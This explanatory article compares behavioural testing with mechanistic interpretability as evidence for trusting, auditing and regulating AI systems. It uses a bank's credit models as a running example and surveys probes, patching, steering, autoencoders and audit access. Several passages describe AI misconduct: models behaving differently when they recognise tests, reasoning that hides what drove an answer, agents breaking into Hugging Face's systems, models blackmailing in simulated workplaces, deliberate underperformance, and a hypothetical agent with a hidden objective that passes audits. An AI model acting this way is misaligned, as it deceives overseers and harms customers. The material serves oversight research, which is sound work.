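# Mechanistic interpretability and behavioural evidence as grounds for trusting and regulating AI systems

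## Two kinds of evidence about an AI system

People can judge an artificial intelligence (AI) system by how it behaves in tests or by what happens inside it. Most current systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, that an automatic training procedure adjusts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of such networks, that developers choose how a model learns but not what it learns. No programmer wrote the rules that the finished model follows, so nobody can look them up. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to recover these rules by explaining a network's behaviour through its internal computations. Behavioural testing is cheaper and remains the default. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how much internal findings should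 count in decisions about whether to trust, audit or license a system.

### Two credit models with the same test results

Suppose a bank is choosing between two models that decide on loan applications. The income model approves anyone who earns more than £40,000 a year. The postcode model ignores income and approves anyone who lives in a district called Northgate. The bank tries both on 200 past applicants, 100 from Northgate and 100 from Southgate. In this sample every Northgate applicant earned more than £40,000 and every Southgate applicant earned less, so the models approve the same 100 people. If 90 of the high earners and 20 of the low earners repaid their loans, each model is right in 170 of the 200 cases, or 85%.

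Over the next year people move house, and the link between income and district weakens.

| Applicants | Number in the test | Number a year later | Income model | Postcode model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate, above £40,000 | 100 | 70 | approves | approves |
| Northgate, below £40,000 | 0 | 30 | refuses | approves |
| Southgate, above £40,000 | 0 | 30 | approves | refuses |
| Southgate, below £40,000 | 100 | 70 | refuses | refuses |

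The models now disagree about 60 people. If high and low earners repay at the same rates as before, the income model is still right 85% of the time, while the postcode model drops to 64%. The bank could not have learned this from the test, because it included nobody from the two groups on which the models differ.

Behavioural evidence comes from a system's outputs, including its written reasoning, its actions and its record in use. Both the 85% and the later 64% are behavioural evidence. Internal evidence comes from a model's weights or from its activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes at each layer while it processes an input. Internal evidence need not amount to a full explanation. Someone who looked inside the postcode model would find, before anyone moved house, that income has no effect on the decision.

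In Barez and colleagues' formal account of the contrast, behavioural study examines a model *f* through pairs (*x*, *f*(*x*)), where *x* comes from a finite test set *D*. Any two models that agree on all of *D* yield the same evidence, however much they differ on other inputs. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this point to safety testing and adds that a record of internal states can distinguish between the rival hypotheses, provided they imply different computations.

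Testing one invented applicant, from Northgate and earning £25,000, would have told the bank's models apart, which is a good argument for better tests. But the tester has to suspect postcode first, and a large model has far more than two factors it might be relying on.

The problem also occurs in practice. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data. They trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, varying only the random starting values in the last stage of training. The ten models differed significantly more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. Two models that behaved almost identically on images from the familiar cameras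 gave markedly different risk estimates on images from the new one.

Better tests would have caught that, but He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, constructed a case where output tests of a given kind cannot help. They compared two networks, one with four units that feed back into one another and one where signals run one way along a chain. After a fixed delay, the two networks' outputs have exactly the same probabilities for every input. The paper defines *D*\* as the information per trial that distinguishes the true mechanism from the nearest one that would make a claim false. Establishing the claim with error risk α takes at least log(1/α)/*D*\* trials on average. For experiments that only set the input and read the output at that delay, *D*\* is zero, so no number of trials is enough. Recording a single interior unit, however, gave odds of 20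 to 1 in about 17 trials.

Language models vary in a similar way to those toy networks. He and colleagues compared ten training runs of one language model that differed only in random seed. On the same task, one run carried the answer in a single attention head (a component that moves information between positions in a text) and was 99% accurate, while another used five heads and was 97% accurate.

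How a model reaches its decisions can matter to a lender even if the correlation continues to hold. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) describes redlining, the illegal practice of using districts to discriminate by race, as the textbook case of a proxy. However, US fair-lending practice generally tolerates inputs that merely correlate with a protected group. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) distinguishes having a proxy among the inputs from using it as one, and treats use as largely a question of causation. Even a model that relies on postcodes may not be using them as a proxy for race. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) gives the example of a loan model that singles out two postcodes, one mostly white and one mostly black. Race does not predict whether an applicant lives in one of the two, so the model is not using them as a proxy for race.

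Internal evidence is also incomplete. Even if the bank knows that a model relies on postcode, it cannot tell from this how many bad loans to expect, because the number depends on who applies. *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) argues more generally that mechanistic analysis can support strong causal claims about a system, but that researchers find it hard to turn those claims into descriptions of behaviour that hold across settings.

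### How testers gather behavioural evidence

The most common tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks are fast and easy to repeat, but the scores can change with the wording of the tasks. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) gave 11 language models 160 harmful requests from a safety benchmark, each in 20 wordings that kept the harmful content the same. The safety score varied by at least 5% between wordings for most of the models, and by as much as 20% for one, Mixtral 8x7B. These models were fairly small, so the size of the effect may be different in the strongest current ones. The researchers' more general concern is that nobody has a theory of which features of a prompt affect a language model's response. Engineers, by contrast, can expect a car that survives a crash at 100 km/h to survive one at 60, because they know which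 physical quantities decide the outcome.

In red-teaming, testers search for inputs that make the system misbehave. Finding one proves that a flaw exists, but the testers may look in the wrong places, so an unsuccessful search proves much less.

A controlled trial compares outcomes with and without the system. The bank could randomly assign applications to the model or to its loan officers and compare repayments. The trial measures the outcome the bank cares about, but it takes time and causes real losses, and the result holds for the applicants of that period.

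Monitoring continues after the decision to deploy. The bank using the postcode model would see repayments among approved customers fall from 90 in 100 to 69 in 100, but only after it had lent the money. It would never learn that 27 of the 30 high earners it refused in Southgate would have repaid. If a model can recognise a test and behave differently during it, which researchers call evaluation awareness, its test results from before deployment may not hold in use at all.

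### Why written reasoning is an output

Many language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Testers can read this text, and it often reveals far more than the answer does. It is still behavioural evidence, because the model produces it in the same way as the answer. At each step, the model's layers compute activations and turn them into the next piece of text. A reader sees the text and has to infer the computation that produced it.

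A model takes its own written reasoning as input, so its answer may depend on that reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two paths from prompt to answer. In faithful reasoning, the prompt influences the answer through the written steps. In unfaithful reasoning, the prompt influences the answer while bypassing the steps, which may still look plausible.

Researchers look for the shortcut by planting a hint in a question, picking out the cases where the hint changed the answer, and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 models whose weights are public. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model, so even the best model left it out about one time in ten. Earlier work had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The exact rates are uncertain,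 because Young also reports that three ways of classifying the same answers gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

The wording of a reasoning step also doesn't show how much the step mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted a model many times from each point in its reasoning and counted how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, a remark about a possible error in the setup did not change the probability of reaching that answer, while a similar remark about the position of one point raised it from about 52% to about 94%. The steps can also be wrong. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that correct answers to school mathematics problems often came with invalid derivations, and more often on harder problems.

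The text an outsider reads may be even further removed from the computation. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the internal computation, the raw reasoning text, a summary of that text, and the explanation shown to users. Each step away from the computation can lose or distort information. For example, a summary may leave out hesitations that a monitor needs to see. Providers differ in which of these they release. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic's interface could return raw reasoning, a summary or neither, while OpenAI's reasoning models returned only summaries.

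Written reasoning can still be useful to a monitor without fully describing the computation, provided it reveals misconduct often enough. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI said that its reasoning monitor would probably have caught them had it been running. Davies and Bearman (2026) cite that case in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, but also collect signs that this kind of monitoring is becoming less effective. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, which can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning remained legible.

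### What an outsider may see

The evidence an outsider can gather depends on how much access the developer or the law gives them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual levels of access.

| Access | What it permits | In the credit example |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sending inputs and reading outputs | Submit an invented Northgate applicant who earns £25,000 |
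| Grey-box | Seeing some internal quantities as well | See the raw score behind each approval |
| White-box | Inspecting and altering all weights and activations | Remove the influence of postcode and see which decisions change |
| Outside-the-box | Reading documents, code and training data | Learn that the training data held no low earners from Northgate |

White-box access includes everything in the black-box and grey-box rows. Outside-the-box access is separate, and an auditor may have it without access to the model itself. Usage of these terms varies, especially "grey-box". *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for an investigator who has a deployed system's logs and prompts but cannot see the model's internals. Developers' own teams may have full access. Outsiders often have only black-box access and, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes, get it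 at the developer's discretion.

How much deeper access adds depends on the question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the audited model each could see and how many queries it could make. One task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. With reasonably large auditor networks, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more internal access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, as one would expect, since the gap is a fact about outputs. Another task was to catch a developer who passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Auditors who saw only yes-or-no outputs did no better than chance, however many queries they made, but improved once they could see the raw score and inner layers. Access also helped most in detecting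 lies by language models, but the gain did not carry over well to new types of lie. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, auditors with full access averaged 0.99 on the type of lie they had trained on and 0.67 on other types.

The terms of access matter as well as the level. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

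### Trust, audit and permission

Evidence about a system can inform three decisions that people often treat as one. A bank deciding whether to rely on a credit model wants to predict how often the model will be right about next year's applicants. The bank's trust is warranted if it relies on the model only as much as the model's accuracy justifies, and relying on it too little is also a mistake.

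An auditor has the narrower job of checking a system against a stated criterion, and that criterion determines which evidence is relevant. In the bank's test, both models approve everyone from Northgate and nobody from Southgate, so an audit of the approval gap between districts must give both the same result. If the criterion forbids deciding by postcode, the income model should pass and the other should fail, but the auditor cannot tell from the bank's test results which model is which. Passing on either criterion does not show that a model predicts repayment well.

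A regulator decides whether anyone may use the system, and on what conditions. That decision depends on the system's reliability, the harm an error would do, the quality of the alternative and the chance of correcting mistakes. The regulator can use conditions to make up for what nobody yet knows about the system. Stanovsky and colleagues do not think benchmark scores can support approval, and would require human oversight wherever the stakes are high and clear warnings elsewhere. Under that approach, a regulator could permit a bank to use a credit model without knowing which of the two it had bought, provided that a loan officer reviewed every decision and the bank reported repayments by district.

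## How researchers look inside a model

A bank with white-box access could find out which of the two credit models it had bought by reading the weights one by one, because a program that simple has so few. A large language model has billions of weights, and hardly any of them means anything by itself, so researchers use less direct methods, which differ in how much they can prove.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to start studying a network. In reverse engineering, researchers break the network into parts, propose a role for each part and then test the proposal. In concept-based work, they begin with a concept, such as postcode or deception, and search the network for whatever corresponds to it.

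Both approaches rely on how a transformer, the usual design for a language model, passes information from layer to layer. For each position in the text, the network starts with a list of numbers that represents the word there, and every layer adds its output to that list. Barez and colleagues write the activation after any layer as the starting list plus everything the components have added so far. Researchers can therefore remove, swap or amplify one contribution and let the rest of the network run as usual.

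### Linear probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from an activation. To build one for postcode, researchers run applications from both districts through the credit model, record the activation *h* at one layer for each application, and label it with the correct district. They then fit a logistic classifier:

*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*)

Here *w*·*h* multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers measure the probe's accuracy on applications they did not use to fit it. Some also fit the same kind of probe to random labels, because high accuracy on those labels would mean that the probe is memorising examples.

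High accuracy shows that a weighted sum can recover the property from that layer. Low accuracy doesn't show that the model lacks the information, which could be in another layer or in a form that no weighted sum can recover.

Sharkey and colleagues stress that probes detect correlations, and that the result depends on choosing the data carefully. In the bank's 200 past applications, every applicant who lived in Northgate earned more than £40,000, and no one else did. A "postcode" probe fitted to those applications might be detecting income instead. If so, it would be 100% accurate on that sample but 70% accurate a year later, when 60 of the 200 applicants no longer fit the pattern.

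### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a model uses a piece of information. Researchers choose two inputs that the model treats differently, say an applicant it approves and one it refuses. They run the approved applicant through the model and record the activation of one component. Then they run the refused applicant, overwrite that component's activation with the recorded one, and let the later layers continue from there. The result is the share of the behaviour that the component restores:

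share restored = (patched score − refused score) / (approved score − refused score)

A share of 0 means the swap made no difference, and a share of 1 means that swapping that one component was enough to turn the refused applicant's score into the approved applicant's. The shares of different components don't have to add up to 1, because components can duplicate each other or have an effect only in combination.

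A patch supports a causal claim only about the inputs that the researchers tried. A small effect is also ambiguous, because other parts of a network can make up for a part that researchers have disabled, a phenomenon that Barez and colleagues mention as the hydra effect.

### Present or used: a worked example

Suppose both credit models are small networks with two numbers in their hidden layer. The first number is the applicant's income in tens of thousands of pounds, minus 4. The second is 1 for Northgate and 0 for Southgate. The networks compute identical hidden layers and differ only in the last step. The income model's score is 2 × the first number, and the postcode model's score is 6 × the second number, minus 2. Each approves anyone with a positive score.

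The bank takes one applicant from Northgate who earns £60,000 and one from Southgate who earns £30,000. It has also fitted a postcode probe, with *w* = (0, 10) and *b* = −5, to a mixed set of applicants.

| | Income model | Postcode model |
|---|---|---|
| Northgate applicant: activation | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Northgate applicant: score | 4 | 4 |
| Southgate applicant: activation | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
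| Southgate applicant: score | −2 | −2 |
| Probe's probability of "Northgate" for the two applicants | 99.3% and 0.7% | 99.3% and 0.7% |
| Southgate score after patching the first number | 4 (share restored: 1) | −2 (share restored: 0) |
| Southgate score after patching the second number | −2 (share restored: 0) | 4 (share restored: 1) |

The probe works equally well on both models because their activations are the same. Both encode postcode, but only the postcode model uses it. A regulator who took the probe's accuracy as evidence of redlining would wrongly accuse the income model.

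Patching the second number into the Southgate run produces the activation (−1, 1). The network would reach the same state for a Northgate applicant on £30,000, so the patch lets the bank test a case missing from its sample. The bank can try patching both numbers, but a language model's activation has thousands of numbers at every layer and every word, so researchers also need ways to decide what to patch.

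### Steering

In steering, researchers add a chosen direction *v* to an activation while the model runs:

*h* → *h* + α*v*

A common choice for *v* is the average activation over inputs that contain some concept, minus the average over similar inputs that do not. The number α sets the strength of the change, and a negative α reverses its direction. In the income model, adding α × (1, 0) to the Southgate applicant's activation turns the refusal into an approval once α exceeds 1. Adding any multiple of (0, 1) does not affect the decision.

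Steering assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Barez and colleagues call this the linear representation hypothesis and treat it as an approximation that holds for some concepts and fails for others. When it holds, researchers can use the same direction *v* both to steer the model and to measure roughly how strongly the concept is present in an activation *h*, by taking the dot product *v*·*h*.

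If behaviour changes as predicted, the direction can influence that behaviour, but the model may not normally produce it that way. For example, researchers have found a direction that makes language models refuse more or fewer requests, but Barez and colleagues caution that models may also represent refusal in other ways that nobody has identified. A large α can also push a network into states that it never reaches on its own. A random direction of the same length is a useful comparison, because any strong push may disturb the output.

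### Sparse autoencoders and superposition

Probes and steering require researchers to name a concept first. Single neurons, each of which produces one number in an activation, are the obvious place to start looking for concepts that nobody has named, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls a famous neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars.

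The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents many more features than its activations have numbers, so the features have to share neurons. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. A space of several thousand dimensions has room for only that many directions at exact right angles, but for far more that are almost at right angles. Features stored along these directions interfere little with one another as long as only a few are active at once.

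A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this sharing. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a long list. The encoder decides how active each feature is, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from those amounts:

*z* = ReLU(*W*₁*h* + *b*)

*ĥ* = *W*₂*z*

loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ × (the sum of the entries of *z*)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list *z* is usually several times longer than *h*, and each column of *W*₂ is the direction of one feature. The first part of the loss penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises feature activity, so a larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate copy of *h*. The penalty depends on the size of the numbers in *z* rather than on how many features are active, because a small change in the weights almost never changes that count, so a penalty based on it would give the training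 procedure no guidance. Researchers usually also fix the length of each column of *W*₂, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking the numbers in *z* and lengthening the columns to match.

Neither part of the loss requires the features to match the ones the model computes with. Suppose the list contains (1, 0) for "red", (0, 1) for "car" and (0.71, 0.71) for "red car". The autoencoder can rebuild the activation (2, 2) from 2 units of "red" and 2 of "car", for a penalty of 4λ, or from 2.83 units of "red car", for a penalty of 2.83λ. Training favours the single feature even if the model handles colour and object separately.

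The result is a list of unlabelled directions, called features. To label one, a person or another model reads the texts on which it is most active and looks for what they have in common. They can check the label by using it to predict where the feature will be active in new text. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that this check cannot distinguish what a feature does from something that tends to occur alongside it. To find out what it does, researchers have to change the feature and see how the model's output changes.

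Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, no longer believes that superposition explains the early evidence. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the image model InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after later improvements to the architecture, with no change in model size or training data. Cammarata offers this view as a working hypothesis and extends it to language models. Barez and colleagues do not regard superposition as established either, partly because polysemantic neurons can appear even when a network has enough neurons for every feature. If neurons can be interpreted after all, researchers can study the model directly, without a second network whose features may not be the model's own.

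### Circuits

A circuit describes how parts of a model work together. Barez and colleagues define it as a subgraph of the model's computation. Its nodes are components or features, and its edges show how information flows between them.

To find the circuit for a capability, researchers collect inputs that exercise it and measure how well the full model does. They then patch the parts of the network one at a time, or estimate the effect of doing so, and discard those that hardly matter. Finally they run what is left, with the activations of every discarded part replaced by neutral values such as averages, and calculate how much of the performance survives:

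share recovered = (circuit's score − score with every part replaced) / (full model's score − score with every part replaced)

Suppose the full model answers 90% of the questions correctly, the circuit alone answers 82%, and the model with every part replaced answers 10%. The circuit then recovers 72 of the 80 percentage points between the full model and the fully replaced one, or 0.9 of the difference, so it is nearly sufficient for those questions. Another mechanism may still contribute to the same behaviour, or produce it on different questions.

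Other researchers trace how a model answers one particular prompt. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers' graph of the model's steps showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before the answer "Austin". To test this, they replaced the feature with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The swap would probably not have had this effect if the graph had been wrong about that step.

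The features in that graph came from a more readable substitute network, which the researchers had trained to imitate the original. The substitute may match the original's outputs without working in the same way. Šekrst and Geld accept that the swap partly answers this worry, because the effect appeared in the original model's output, but the features were still the substitute's. Each graph also takes a lot of human effort. According to Barez and colleagues, most current methods explain how a model produces one specific token, the word or word fragment it outputs in a single step. Behaviour that unfolds over many steps is much harder to trace, and most misconduct by an AI agent would be of this kind.

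### Natural language autoencoders

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describe activations in ordinary English, so researchers don't have to label features. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an account for general readers, describes how the method converts an activation into text and the text back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) give the technical details in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

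The method uses three copies of the same model. The target reads some text, and the researchers record its activation *h* at one layer, typically about two-thirds of the way through. The verbaliser receives *h* in the place where a word would normally go and writes a description *z*, made up of four or five short passages. The reconstructor reads only *z* and outputs its best guess at the activation, *ĥ*. Training then reduces the average error over a large number of activations:

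loss = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

Training leaves the target unchanged. It adjusts the reconstructor by ordinary regression and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure the result by the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the loss divided by the average squared distance of activations from their mean. If that average is 1.0 and the loss is 0.3, the score is 0.7. Their Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8.

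The loss does not require the descriptions to be in readable English, so the researchers first trained the verbaliser on text summaries by Claude Opus 4.5 and then penalised it for drifting from that style. To check whether the two networks were using a private code, they also paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information.

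A description can still be false, because the reconstructor needs only enough information to identify the activation. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description made up of two claims, that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim, so the second could be wrong without making the reconstruction worse. A false statement can even improve the reconstruction by pointing the reconstructor towards roughly the right region. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports cases in which the reconstruction depends on the wording of a false claim.

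Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (2026), found a related gap. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev's descriptions identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes classified the same activations better. Chalnev concluded that the high retrieval rate mostly confirmed that the round trip worked and was only weak evidence of the descriptions' quality.

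Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured how often these descriptions are wrong. They took four natural language autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models and checked each claim in their descriptions against the text the target had been reading. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. In one example from a similar autoencoder that Lek and colleagues trained themselves, the source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description got the topic right but gave the name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. The released autoencoders' descriptions are still informative. Another model that saw only those descriptions chose the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time.

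More training does not seem to eliminate false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their rate stayed roughly flat during training, even though one might expect it to fall because deleting true claims damaged reconstruction more than deleting false ones. When Lek and colleagues retrained the method on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

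The loss can also fail to reward a true statement, because it depends only on the average of the activations that fit a description. Lek and colleagues give the example of an activation that is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. A description that correctly says "horizontal" rules out up and down. But right and left average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the reconstructor's best guess doesn't change and its expected squared error stays at 2.

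Researchers can test a description by editing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet that ended in "grab it", and the description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. About half the time, the model ended the next line with "mouse" or "house", which is good evidence that the activation influences the rhyme. But when the researchers overwrote the activation instead of steering it, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. Overwriting worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier work had located the planning, so the failure on Opus 4.6 may only mean that the researchers chose the wrong layer.

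Researchers can easily catch invented details about the source text because they have the text. Claims about what the model believes or intends are harder to check, and the measurements by Lek and colleagues do not cover them. Anthropic advises readers to look for recurring themes and to confirm them by other methods. Computation also limits the method, since the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every activation, whereas a probe computes one weighted sum.

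Some methods of translating activations into words take less computation but give less detail. One of these, the Jacobian lens, applies a single matrix to a layer's activations and returns a list of words. Researchers obtain the matrix by measuring how small changes to an activation affect later parts of the network and averaging over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improve the lens mainly by discarding groups of activations that produce poor readings.

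### Comparing a model before and after training

Developers often train a model further to make it more helpful or to remove a fault. Researchers who have both versions can run the same input *x* through each and subtract:

Δ(*x*) = *h* after training − *h* before training

When researchers compare two versions of a model, whatever the versions share cancels out, which leaves much less to explain. They average the differences over many inputs, or train one sparse autoencoder on both models and look for features that only one of them uses. The result depends on which activations they compare. For example, if retraining turned the bank's income model into the postcode model, only the last step would change, so the difference in the hidden layer would be zero for every applicant.

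Comparing a model's activations before and after training shows where training changed them. To test whether a change affects behaviour, researchers can add the difference to the old model's activations, or subtract it from the new model's, and see whether the behaviour changes too. The comparison misses any flaw that both versions share, and an outsider who has only the finished model cannot make it.

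Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, put such differences into words. They took models trained to conceal a secret word and fed the verbaliser the difference between each model and its original. The resulting text revealed the word for most of the models, and training the verbaliser further on such differences improved its results on models it had not seen. The researchers could easily score these results because they knew the secret words, but nobody has an answer to check against for an ordinary model.

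### From correlation to explanation

The methods differ in the strongest claim that each can support by itself.

| Kind of claim | Methods | What the bank could say |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Probes, unverified features of a sparse autoencoder, differences between two versions of a model | "Postcode is readable from the hidden layer" |
| Causal intervention | Activation patching, steering | "Changing the postcode number changes the decision" |
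| Full explanation | Circuits that researchers have tested by intervention and that account for the behaviour on all relevant inputs | "The score is 6 × the postcode number − 2, and nothing else affects it" |

Natural language autoencoders are hard to place in the table because their text often sounds like a full explanation, but an unchecked sentence may not even identify a real correlation. Such a sentence is best treated as a hypothesis, which can move up the scale if a patching or steering experiment supports it. A probe gives much narrower information, but researchers can measure its error rate on labelled examples.

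In 2026, most interpretability work on large language models falls between finding correlations and intervening on the model to test causes. Full explanations exist for small networks and some narrow tasks. In larger models, Barez and colleagues say, researchers often cannot tell whether the mechanism they have found is the only one behind a behaviour.

Two leading teams have stopped making complete explanation of models their main goal. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that they had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems whose solution would directly help with safety. Anthropic's team described a similar shift a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). It now gives priority to work that should improve safety immediately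 or within 6 to 18 months, partly out of concern that written reasoning will reveal less to monitors as models improve. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, though Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

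## The view that some safety claims need internal evidence

Suppose the bank has an AI agent built on a large language model process its loan applications, with instructions to approve anyone who is likely to repay. One version of the agent follows these instructions. A second version acquired a hidden objective in training, meaning a goal it pursues without revealing it, and pushes applicants towards an overpriced insurance policy. It also recognises audits, perhaps because test applications arrive in tidy batches, and follows its instructions until the audit ends. If the bank runs 1,000 test applications, both versions give the same answers.

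Testing the postcode model with a single invented applicant would have exposed it. With the agent, even a well-chosen applicant is useless if the agent can detect that the applicant is invented. But the two versions of the agent behave differently with real customers, so their weights must differ, and an investigator who can examine the agent's internals has a chance of finding the difference.

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) base their position on regulation on the argument that behavioural tests, however well designed, cannot certify that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing produces the same test results as a model that never had one. This assumes that the concealment is complete. As evidence that models can tell tests from real use, they cite experiments in which models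 from several developers resorted to blackmail in simulated workplaces. Those experiments were themselves behavioural tests, so they also show that models sometimes misbehave during testing.

### Matching claims to evidence

Seth and Sankarapu do not want internal evidence for everything. They match types of claim to types of evidence as follows.

| Claim about the model | Behavioural evidence | Internal evidence |
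|---|---|---|
| Its bias or robustness stays within stated limits | Sufficient | Not needed |
| It has a certain capability | Sufficient | Not needed |
| It has no hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
| It does not deceive | Insufficient | Needed |

The first two rows cover what they call decomposable claims, which testers can break down into measurements against a fixed standard. Testers can measure the gap between the bank's approval rates in Northgate and Southgate from outputs, and if a model writes a working computer virus, that output shows it is capable of doing so. The last two rows cover absence claims, which assert that a model lacks some property.

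The table has no row for the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Elsewhere, Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural evidence for narrow limits on capability but reject it for limits on catastrophic capability. Presumably they require more certainty about catastrophic capability, since tests for both kinds of limit fail in the same way if the model deliberately underperforms.

They call a safety claim fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. "Our agent has no hidden objective, because it passed 1,000 tests" is fragile because passing tests is the wrong kind of evidence for that claim. If the developer also keeps the tests secret, no independent party can reproduce the check. A fragile claim may still be true, but the danger is that regulators and the public will treat it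 as better supported than it is.

### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu argue that governments have begun to rely on fragile claims. For each law or guideline, they compare the access that its accepted evidence assumes with the access independent evaluators can usually get. They call any shortfall the audit gap. They give a green rating when there is no gap, amber when better access arrangements could close it, and red when evaluators would need access that nobody yet provides at scale.

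Their inventory has 21 entries, including 17 national and international instruments adopted since 2019 in at least 13 jurisdictions. Three entries are rated red: the parts of the EU's AI Act on human oversight and conformity checks, California's SB 53, and an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed. Sixteen are amber, and a United Nations resolution has no rating. Only Singapore's AI Verify scheme is partly green, because most of what it requires developers to show can be measured from outputs.

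These ratings are hard to reconcile with the definition. SB 53 accepts developers' own reports as evidence, and those reports require only behavioural tests and documents. Seth and Sankarapu rate it red because they think the claims about catastrophic risk behind the reports need deeper evidence. They are therefore measuring the gap between the available evidence and a claim they read into the law. Someone who thinks the law requires only careful risk management would see a smaller gap, and Seth and Sankarapu concede that many governments may have deliberately chosen accountable procedures over proof. They also checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts.

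Seth and Sankarapu expect the gap to persist because three pressures favour quick behavioural tests: companies want to release products fast, governments want their own industries to compete, and output tests are easier to run. Once regulators accept such tests, later laws are likely to copy the standard. They call these pressures an "incentive gradient" but do not claim to have proved that it causes the gap.

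They also see a retreat from verification, and count Google DeepMind's move away from ambitious reverse engineering as part of it. That reading is doubtful because the internal evidence they propose for audits consists of probes, activation patching and comparisons before and after training, none of which requires a complete explanation of a model. Developers can therefore give up on full explanation and still use more internal evidence than before. Anthropic's team made a shift similar to Google DeepMind's over the year to December 2026, and one of its priorities is now monitors that read activations.

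### What white-box access adds to an audit

The argument about hidden objectives is a fairly recent basis for regulation. Casper and colleagues had already made a broader case for white-box audits in 2024, based mainly on how auditors find faults.

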